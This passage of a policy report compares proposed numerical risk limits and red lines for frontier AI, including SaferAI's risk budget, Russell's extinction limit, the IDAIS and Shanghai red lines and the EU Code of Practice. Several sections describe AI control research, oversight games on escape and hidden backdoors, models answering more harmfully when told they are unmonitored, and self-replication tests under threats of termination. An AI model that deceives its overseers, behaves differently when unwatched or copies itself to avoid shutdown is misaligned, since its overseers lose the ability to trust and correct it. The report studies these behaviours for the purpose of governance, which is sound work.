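On the four-part test, the weapons threshold has a unit (a model) but no size of harm or period. It gives only part of a probability, because the 25 points apply once somebody has decided to attack. Raman and colleagues also leave the decision incomplete, writing only that strict capability thresholds "could" stop development or release. Their limits would let a company act before anyone can estimate the risk well, which is an advantage over waiting. But a company that followed them exactly still couldn't tell the public how much risk it was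 accepting.

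## Proposals that give a probability

A few researchers have given the kind of probability the Berkeley team left blank. Their figures range from a 10% chance a year of damage to critical infrastructure to a one in a billion chance a year of human extinction. Most are illustrations or remarks in interviews, and only one comes with a method for applying it to a particular model.

### SaferAI's risk budget

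The method comes from SaferAI, the group whose researchers later graded the twelve company frameworks. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start from a risk tolerance. They want developers to eventually state it as a probability and severity of harm per unit of time. Until estimates improve, they would accept a harm described in words, as long as the probability is a number. Their example is "no more than 10% chance per year" that a large language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

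Campos and colleagues offer a 10% annual chance of damage only to show the form a tolerance could take. It would be loose as an actual limit, because it compounds to about 65% over a decade and "damage" could mean damage to one substation or to a national grid.

Testers can't observe a yearly probability directly, so the developer has to translate the tolerance into things its staff can measure. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work, for example by counting how often users get around them each month. The developer sets a threshold for each. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs, or development stops until they do.

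A risk model links the tolerance and the two thresholds, so fixing any two determines the third. In an invented example, a company accepts a 1% chance per year of a major cyberattack using its model, and attackers can misuse the model only by stealing it. If a thief would have a 20% chance of carrying out the attack, the chance of theft must stay below 5% a year (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). If a stronger model would give the thief a 50% chance, the chance of theft must stay below 2%. A company that can't get the chance of theft below 5% therefore can't build the stronger model. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in this position because they have few safeguards against the worst risks, which leaves the model's capability as the thing they can adjust.

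They suggest estimating the links through structured surveys of experts. A developer might ask experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would make up a test whose score, unlike xAI's pass marks, has a known meaning outside the laboratory.

Campos and colleagues also give a numerical example, which they label fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, its developer must maintain security level 3 (the third of RAND's five levels) to keep "the risk of causing economic damages below $500M below 1% per year". The first "below" should almost certainly be "above", since no one needs that much security to prevent small losses. A later study by Stelling and colleagues states the limit correctly.

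On that reading, the example meets all four parts of the test, which no company framework does. The unit is its weakest part, because Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems but also describe it as a budget that each developer can "spend" on different capabilities. If ten developers each use the full 1% a year, the chance of at least one such disaster is nearly 10% a year.

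The example also covers only one route to harm, theft of the model. Security level 3 makes a model harder to steal, but it does not stop a customer from getting the model to help with an attack. The developer would need a second pair of thresholds for that route, and the combined risk from both routes would have to stay within the same 1%.

For the most capable models, Campos and colleagues want a further safeguard, called assurance processes, to provide positive evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe. They note that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a process that gives strong guarantees for large language models, and they ask developers for credible plans to create one. This is hard to reconcile with their rule that development must stop when safeguards fall short, which, applied strictly, would stop any model that needs an assurance process.

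Under this proposal, regulators should ideally set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft. Until then, companies should set their own tolerances, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

They concede that linking test scores to real-world risk remains challenging. In Anterola and colleagues' 2026 cyber model, for example, even the starting figure for the yearly cost of cybercrime was uncertain by a factor of ten. Insurers might be able to help. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The precedent is encouraging because it puts numbers on terrorism, the kind of deliberate act for which Britain's nuclear regulator avoids numerical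 estimates. But estimating what an attack would cost gives only the size of the harm, and someone still has to estimate how likely the attack is.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder, wants AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence, a theoretical AI that surpasses humans in every respect, before they release it. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist who approved the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. Before that test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) quotes Tegmark as insisting that companies "have to calculate the percentage". His own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential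 threat. He hoped that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

Tegmark asks companies to estimate the risk but doesn't propose a limit. The lack of a limit would hardly matter if the estimate were 90%, because almost nobody would defend going ahead, but companies that estimated 0.1% would have no guidance on what to do next.

The historical number is uncertain too. According to The Guardian, Compton said in a 1959 interview that the odds of a runaway reaction were "slightly less" than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, puts the figure at less than 3 in 100,000, which is 90 times as high, and calls the story apocryphal. "Slightly less" also sounds more like a comparison with a limit than the result of a calculation. If Compton did have a limit in mind,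 it was a complete risk threshold, because it specified the harm (the end of humanity), the unit (one explosion) and the decision (whether to go ahead with the test).

### What the oversight paper measured

Engels and colleagues studied how often one possible way to control AI systems smarter than people would work. In this method, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on.

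Researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. They used the results to give each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about 10 games in 11. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking they used as a stand-in for general intelligence, and fitted lines to the results. They used the lines to project how a chain of overseers would do against a system rated 400 points above the first overseer.

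| Game | What the overseer has to do | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group of villagers identify the one secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that another model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping over five simulated months | 9.4% |

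The Debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In all four games, success falls further when the system at the top is stronger.

Overseeing a stronger system through a chain of intermediate models can work better than overseeing it directly because the gap at each step is smaller, though every step has to succeed. If the overseer would have an even chance in a game against a system 400 points above it, the paper's formula gives a 76% chance of success at each of two steps with one intermediate model, or a 58% chance that both succeed. In a game that favours the system being overseen, the extra step lowers the chance of success.

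These figures are projections from simple games. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the results for chains, assuming that the steps are independent and the fitted lines continue. They also told the models to behave badly, and a model that role-plays an escape might not be able to carry one out. In Backdoor Code, more intelligent models were better at writing flaws that worked, but no better at hiding them.

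Tegmark's 90% does not appear in the paper's main text. It may come from the failure rates in two of the games, Wargames (90.6%) and Backdoor Code (90.0%). The failure rate in Debate was 48%. Because the probability falls by almost half when researchers switch games, a company can't yet use it to judge how likely it is to lose control of a real system. Engels and colleagues are more cautious, writing that their success rate would serve as an estimate of that risk once researchers have applied the method in more realistic settings.

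Their most useful idea for anyone writing a limit is the "control half-life", the number of rounds of oversight after which the chance of still being in control falls to one half. If each round has a chance p of permanent failure, the chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The half-life is 69 rounds if p is 1%, and about seven if p is 10%. A limit on the Compton constant therefore has to specify how many times companies may take the risk. For example, a limit of 1 in a million for each new system would allow a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 over a hundred systems.

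### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a limit on the risk of extinction from AI. He gave it on 2 December 2025 in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said people would find a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" reasonable. He wanted confidence that the risk from AI is no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards.

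In a press interview from the same month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reached a similar number by comparing AI with nuclear power. He argued that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

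The nuclear starting point is questionable. The US limit for damage to a reactor core, which Engels and colleagues also cite, is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times looser than Russell's figure for a meltdown. Core damage is not always a full meltdown, which may explain part of the gap. Tightening the US limit by the same factor of 10 to 100 would give an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. On the other hand, extinction is far more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown, and regulators such as the Dutch tighten their limits much faster than the death toll rises. Russell's number could reasonably be much higher or much lower.

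The number is not outlandish, though. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million chance per year of everyone dying equals an average of 80 deaths a year, not counting the future generations who would never be born. Russell presents the number as what humanity would accept, but he infers this from other hazards rather than from asking people.

His claim about current systems also depends on a time period he doesn't give. Both of his multiples imply that today's risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. The same article reports much higher estimates from the heads of AI companies, between 10% and 25%. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year, but spread over a decade it is about 1 in 100 a year.

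Russell's limit applies to the decision whether to allow a system's release, which comes from his earlier testimony to the US Senate. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) gave no number, but argued that developers should have to show regulators rigorously that a system is safe before releasing it. He said governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way.

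| Proposal | Size of harm | Numerical probability | Period and unit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, infrastructure example | No figure for "damage" | 10% | A year; a language model | Stop development if safeguards fall short |
| SaferAI, fictional cyber example | Over $500 million | 1% | A year; probably one developer | Same |
| Tegmark | Loss of control of superintelligence | No limit | None | Calculate the probability before release |
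| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million; up to ten times stricter in the interview | A year; apparently all AI | No release until the developer shows it is safe |

Russell's proposal passes if his 2023 and 2025 testimony is combined, and SaferAI's cyber example passes if a small error is corrected. But SaferAI's numbers are placeholders, so Russell's proposal is the only one of these that its author recommends.

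### Testing a limit of one in a million

A limit of one in a million a year, 100 times looser than Russell's, can serve as a test of whether anyone could apply an extinction limit. British nuclear regulation treats the same risk of death to an individual as broadly acceptable. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the risk of extinction, so a society could arrive at this limit without giving extinction any special weight.

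Experts' guesses at the chance of catastrophe, often called p(doom), vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The other estimates below have no stated time frame, so the table spreads them evenly over a century.

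| Who | Estimate | Yearly equivalent | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99% or more | 4.5% or more | 45,000 or more |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% in a decade | Over 1% | Over 10,000 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | 0.29% | 2,900 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 20% | 0.22% | 2,200 |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 10% | 0.11% | 1,100 |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Negligible | Unknown | Possibly below 1 |

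Five of the six estimates are at least a thousand times over the limit, so the differences among them, a factor of about 40, don't affect whether they exceed it. The more important disagreement is between those five and LeCun.

Even a regulator that is 99% sure LeCun is right and the risk is zero would estimate a risk above the limit if it gave a 1% chance to Hubinger being right that the risk is about 1% a year. Its overall estimate would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 100 times the limit. To conclude that AI is safe enough, the regulator would have to be more than 99.99% sure that Hubinger is wrong.

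That much confidence is hard to justify. A developer can't rely on a clean record, because ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, or three million years for a yearly rate. The developer would have to rely on a theoretical argument, which might be wrong. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the real risk would then be 1% a year, the chance of a mistake alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is ten times the limit.

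Experts do make such mistakes. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, nine years after Trinity. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it was 15. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation, and the number of deaths it caused is disputed.

### False precision and the burden of proof

Critics can fairly call a number like one in 100 million false precision, because nobody can measure the risk to within a factor of a thousand. Comparing the risk with an exact limit could make a guess look scientific. Asked whether there was a reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk, Russell said it was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work". As far as he knew, one prominent economist's figure of 25% was just a best guess.

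He would put the burden of proof on the developer. If a company can't show that its system meets the limit, it shouldn't build the system, and not knowing the risk is no excuse. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would decline. The example shows that a probability that sounds small can be far too high, but it doesn't establish what the limit for AI should be, because AI promises far more than five minutes saved.

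The reply works well against a company that calls the risk impossible to estimate and carries on anyway, because wide uncertainty doesn't place the risk below the limit. It also greatly weakens the charge of false precision, because the exact limit hardly matters. With Hubinger's or Pichai's estimate, the answer is the same whether the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year or one in a billion.

But a limit that always gives the same result can't be used to compare developers. A company that cut its extinction risk from 1% a year to 0.01% would have done something extremely valuable, yet its risk would still be 100 times the limit of one in a million. The comparison with medicines also fails, because drug companies can meet their burden of proof by running trials and nobody can run a trial for extinction. In practice, Russell's limit would ban the most powerful systems until there is a new way to prove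 them safe. He may be content with that, since he signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban.

Limits on smaller harms are easier to use because regulators could eventually check the estimates against events. Suppose 20 developers each claim to keep the chance of causing more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Together, they should cause at most about one such incident every five years on average. If there were five in that time, either the companies' estimates were far too low or they had been very unlucky. The chance of that many is less than half a percent if the claims are true and the incidents are independent. A regulator could then demand stronger safeguards from all 20. Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". For damage on the scale of SaferAI's example, governments could start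 with a rough number and correct it.

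## Red lines as an alternative to risk limits

Russell's limit on extinction risk depends on an estimate that nobody can make reliably. A red line avoids part of this problem because it forbids a behaviour or use regardless of the estimated risk. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on things "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

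Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance each year of copying itself to outside computers without permission, and that one such escape in 1,000 leads to a disaster. The risk of disaster is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 a year. A regulator with a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow the model, but would need both numbers to decide. A regulator with a red line against unauthorised copying can ignore how often escapes lead to disaster, but still has to decide whether a 1% chance of copying breaks the rule.

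People also use the term more loosely. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) uses "red line" for the point in a company's framework at which the company must pause and reassess how to make a system safe. This kind of red line is a risk or capability threshold, since the company can continue once its safeguards are good enough.

### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, 24 scientists and policy experts agreed on five red lines in Beijing at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and British government officials, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*.

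These are the five lines, from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* and a report by Silicon UK:

- **Replication and improvement:** A system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- **Power seeking:** It must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
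- **Weapons:** It must not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** It must not be able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- **Deception:** It must not be able to mislead its creators about how likely it is to cross the other lines.

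The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, so a system can cross them without doing anything, whereas the line on power seeking forbids conduct. The line on weapons depends on the word "substantially", which the Berkeley researchers later tried to define with their 25-point limit.

Later statements added more about enforcement than about the lines themselves. At the next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, participants worked on mechanisms to enforce the Beijing lines (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). Their statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as Beijing's. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Russell does. The signatories also called for emergency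 plans and independent research on verification (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024). In 2025, Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that again called for red lines, and for research on safe-by-design systems (Concordia AI's *Special Edition* covers the signing).

### The Global Call and its deadline

Campaigners launched the Global Call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025 with more than 200 prominent supporters. By July 2026 it had more than 300, including 15 Nobel or Turing prize winners and 11 former heads of state and ministers, and more than 90 organisations had also signed. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed as individuals. Z.ai, which had not published its own safety framework, was the only one of the twenty Seoul signatories to sign as an organisation.

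The campaign asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It gives examples of possible red lines but doesn't endorse any, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats.

Its clearest examples concern how people use AI, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system or using one to generate child sexual abuse material. Understanding these requires no capability test. The examples about AI behaviour contain more conditions. One would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure, so a company could release such an agent under controls and argue about whether those controls were adequate.

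The campaign also says companies have begun to put red lines into practice, and cites OpenAI's rule about halting development at its Critical level for hacking. But that rule allowed the release of Astra, which a prohibition that applies "under any circumstances" would have prevented.

No agreement of the kind the campaign wants appears to exist as of early December 2026. The campaign suggested on its website that states endorse initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February and produce a defined set at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. Its progress report, covering the period up to mid-2026, lists talks with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries, one during the Delhi summit, but no government endorsement of a common set. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still cited a UN scientific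 panel's view that shared thresholds are urgently needed.

The campaign had requested an agreement, but as its final step it hoped only for a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a ministerial statement launching them, by the end of 2026. The closest governments have come this year is probably Trump and Xi's unwritten understanding on military AI.

### Shanghai's red and yellow lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, published a framework that pairs each red line with an earlier warning, called a "yellow line". They meant it as a model for AI developers to adopt. Yellow lines had already appeared in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed only basic testing for models below the line and more rigorous assurance for those above it.

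The two lines create three zones. A model in the green zone is ready for routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer suspends development or deployment until it has adequately mitigated the risk.

The red lines describe unacceptable outcomes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes the one for biology as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A good search engine would cross this line if it were read literally, so evaluators have to decide how much a model must lower the barriers to cross it.

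Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) concludes that none of the 18 models tested had crossed a red line.

| Danger | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model past the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model past the yellow line, according to the summary |
| Self-replication; deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
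| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Could not rule out that most models were yellow |

The result for AI research shows how much a model's rating depends on the test. Researchers tried to trick each model into giving harmful answers, sometimes telling it that it was being monitored and sometimes that it was not. A model's safety score is 1 minus any increase in the rate of harmful answers when it is told it is unmonitored. The yellow line is a score of 0.8.

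In one version of the test, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers 13% of the time when monitored and 35% when not, so it scored 0.78, just past the yellow line. The detailed results include this crossing, but the summary states that no model crossed. (DeepSeek-R1 did better in a second test, in which models judged the safety of answers.) OpenAI's o4-mini gave harmful answers 36% of the time but got a perfect score because the rate was the same in both conditions. The test measures whether a model behaves worse when it appears to be unmonitored. That is a plausible sign of deception, but it is very different from AI research escaping human control.

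Shanghai AI Lab also wrote that the red line for this danger "cannot be reliably defined using current evaluation methodologies", so the finding that no model crossed it means very little.

The laboratory has since tested newer models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 models available by the end of January 2026. The best model scored 0.335 out of 1 on a benchmark of autonomous hacking in 32 simulated environments, according to Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*. Those results are now old for such a fast-moving field. By August 2026, risk indices on a separate monitoring platform run by Concordia had risen severalfold as "multiple models cross key threshold", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The platform uses its own indices, so this doesn't necessarily mean that any model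 had crossed one of the framework's red lines.

A second version of the framework followed in July 2026. That November, Tse and colleagues from Concordia and Z.ai adapted it for open-weight models. They call the zones "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "unacceptable", like the three regions in British nuclear regulation but without the numbers. They place a model in a zone by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together exceed society's ability to withstand the harm.

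The same model could therefore be red today and yellow in two years, for instance if suppliers of synthetic DNA start checking every order. This is sensible, but it makes Shanghai's red line a risk threshold without figures rather than an absolute prohibition. On the four-part test, it specifies a decision (suspend) and a unit (a model) but no size of harm, probability or period. An open-weight model reaches every country at once, so its risk probably depends most on the least prepared society.

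Tse and colleagues recommend restricted or staged release for a yellow open-weight model. They cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3, which security partners tested before Z.ai gave others access and then published the weights. The developer suspends release of a red model. If evaluators discover that a model is red only after its weights are published, nobody can recall it.

### Three hard cases for self-replication

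Bans on self-replication can differ in what they rule out, even though this looks like one of the simplest red lines. The Beijing statement forbids systems that can copy themselves without human "approval and assistance". The Global Call's example forbids developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". A third possible rule would forbid only the act of unauthorised copying, not the ability to do it.

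| The model... | Beijing statement | Global Call example | Ban on the act only |
|---|---|---|---|
| can copy itself without permission but never has | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| copies itself in a test because researchers told it to | Crossed if it could also do so unasked | Same | Not crossed |
| copies itself at work with permission | Crossed if it could do so without approval or help | Crossed if it could do so without permission | Not crossed |

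A model that can copy itself but hasn't is already over the red line under either published wording, so the rule is a capability threshold. Someone then has to define "can". A model might know every command needed to copy itself but have no access to its own weights. If that counts as being unable, a developer can bring a model back under the threshold with better security, just as a company reduces residual risk with safeguards. The rule also needs a minimum success rate to settle whether a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts counts as able.

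A ban on the act alone avoids these questions, but regulators could apply it only after a model had copied itself. By then there might be copies they couldn't find.

When a model copies itself in a test, it has the researchers' permission, so the copying itself is acceptable, but it is evidence of what the model could do unasked. A failure is weaker evidence that the model can't copy itself, because a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of failing every time in a test of 50. That same model would make about 1,000 copies in a million attempts. The model may also recognise the test and hold back.

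A model might be able to copy itself but have no tendency to, so Shanghai AI Lab assesses both capability and tendency. Liu and colleagues added a scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of termination. If the model copies itself in two out of 100 such runs, it has arguably broken an absolute ban on the behaviour. A regulator might reasonably object that the scenario was contrived, but it would then be judging how likely the behaviour is in ordinary use.

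An engineer might let an AI agent start more copies of itself to handle a busy day. This is harmless, and a ban on unauthorised copying shouldn't cover it. But an agent that can copy itself with permission can usually do so without it, unless a technical control prevents this. Without such a control, both published rules would forbid the agent, even if it has never copied itself without permission.

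It is also unclear what counts as permission. A company might approve each copy individually, or approve a month of automated research that includes making copies. The developer of an open-weight model has in effect let everyone copy it, so it is unclear whose approval counts. The ban on self-improvement is even harder to apply, because AI already speeds up Anthropic's work on its own models. Staff approve of that research but may not approve each step.

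### Is it easier to agree on a red line?

The main argument for red lines is political. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who leads the French Center for AI Safety and helped organise the Global Call, said that if nations can't agree on what to do with AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do" (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025)). Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there.

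Red lines also suit risks that nobody can quantify. At the Seoul summit, Brian Tse of Concordia AI argued for them from the precautionary principle. He argued that because the future of AI is highly uncertain and the stakes are large, governments should agree on which risks are intolerable without waiting for precise estimates.

The best example of a red line is the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Neither government had to estimate the probability that a machine would start a war. The agreement was also probably easy for them to accept, since neither had shown much wish to give up control of its missiles.

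There is less evidence of agreement on harder cases. The campaign reports that the same six dangers, including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, came up "independently" at every workshop. But the campaign's organisers were involved in the workshops, which weakens the claim of independence, and participants who agree that a danger belongs on the list may disagree about what to forbid. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), on one such meeting, also has chapters on critical infrastructure and human rights.

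### Vagueness, verification and enforcement

Vague wording probably explains some of the agreement. People who disagree about how much power an AI system should have can all accept that it shouldn't increase its power "unduly". Futurism found the Venice statement relatively vague about what the risks are and how they might arise. Supporters can reasonably answer that diplomats often agree on a principle first and define it later, but agreeing on definitions may be as hard as settling the argument over a risk limit that the red line was meant to avoid.

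Red lines can also be too specific. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that a rule against, say, giving instructions for making controlled drugs needs a new version for every dangerous output and context, so regulators would always be reacting to the last failure. The paper instead proposes drawing lines around the patterns of reasoning that produce dangerous answers. The Beijing lines are broad enough to avoid an endless list of rules, but that breadth makes them vague.

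To verify compliance, the Global Call proposes an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with standard audits. It cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile, but they would have to infer from tests whether an AI model could copy itself or deceive its makers. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues say auditors must also test what someone could make the model do after further training, which requires full access to its weights.

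The Venice approach makes developers prove that their systems won't cross a line, which helps with companies that won't cooperate. But no developer can prove this with certainty. If the authority accepts 99% confidence, it tolerates up to a 1% chance that the system will cross the line, and it should specify the period. It has then set a numerical limit on the probability of forbidden behaviour, though it still doesn't have to estimate the resulting harm.

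Under the campaign's plan, enforcement would fall mostly to national governments, which would license advanced systems and punish violations. American participation is unlikely while Trump opposes international regulation. The campaigners point out that smaller countries agreed treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons without the largest military powers. However, the nuclear-armed states stayed out of the nuclear ban and kept their weapons. Similarly, if the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, its members could bar forbidden models from their own markets but couldn't stop American and Chinese companies, which make up most frontier developers, from building them.

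## Thresholds in European and American law

There is no international agreement on frontier AI, so binding rules come from individual jurisdictions. The European Union and California already have laws under which developers define thresholds, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the EU's rules, a company that finds its model's risk unacceptable should stop, but the company decides what counts as unacceptable. California's law defines the harm in figures but doesn't require anyone to stop. Neither sets a maximum acceptable probability of harm.

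### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act sets no limit on the risk from general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "systemic risk", and the European Commission can designate other models as having it too. Systemic risks are those that are specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. The Commission's guidance says the rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

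The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggested that the Commission raise the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider capabilities as well as compute.

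The compute threshold determines only which companies have to assess their models. A specialised biology model trained with less compute could be more dangerous than a general chatbot above the threshold, but it would be exempt from the extra duties unless the Commission designated it. A model above the threshold can be sold as long as its developer meets those duties.

### What the Code of Practice requires

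Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, without much detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. It is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the process that a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market:

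1. Identify the systemic risks. The list must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. Estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk.
3. Apply "acceptance criteria", with a safety margin, to each risk and to the overall risk.
4. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable.

In the second step, signatories estimate a probability, which most company frameworks do not require. But signatories may give the estimate in words. The code's examples include "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high", and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros.

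For the acceptance criteria, a company has to define "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four dangers that every signatory must consider. For other risks it can use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. The tiers have to meet three conditions:

- They describe what a model can do. They may also refer to a model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures.
- They are measurable.
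- At least one tier is higher than the model has reached.

Because of the condition about capabilities, a company can't rely on a risk threshold alone. SaferAI's example of a 1% yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage could be part of a tier for cyberattacks, but the company would still have to specify a capability. The rule resembles the Centre for the Governance of AI's advice to base day-to-day decisions on capability thresholds, except that the Centre wanted a risk threshold to underlie them and the code makes that optional.

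The condition about an unreached tier means that a company must always have a tier above those it has reached. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for hacking, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, so as a signatory it would need a tier above Critical, unless the companion document it wrote for legal purposes already has one. The rule makes sense as a way to prepare for the next model, and it also shows that reaching a tier isn't supposed to end development.

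The safety margin has to account for improvements in the model after testing, capabilities that tests miss, and safeguards that people get around. It must be "appropriate", but the code sets no minimum size, so a company could double its risk estimate or multiply it by ten. Requiring a margin is still an improvement, because Ziosi and colleagues found that company thresholds often had none.

Signatories must judge the overall risk as well as each individual one. If a company accepted a 1% yearly chance of disaster from each of four independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year would be about 3.9%, and the company would have to explain why that total was acceptable too. The code doesn't include a method for combining risks that the company has described only as "moderate" or "unlikely".

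The duty not to proceed covers development and use as well as release, as the Seoul commitments do. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it "as necessary". It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Like the Seoul commitments, the code makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, though a signatory can consider what competing models can do when it estimates its own model's risk. The code waives its security requirements for a model less capable than one anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

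### How the wording changed in drafting

The experts revised the code several times. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) kept the objectives of the second draft (December 2024) but refined its commitments after feedback from companies and others.

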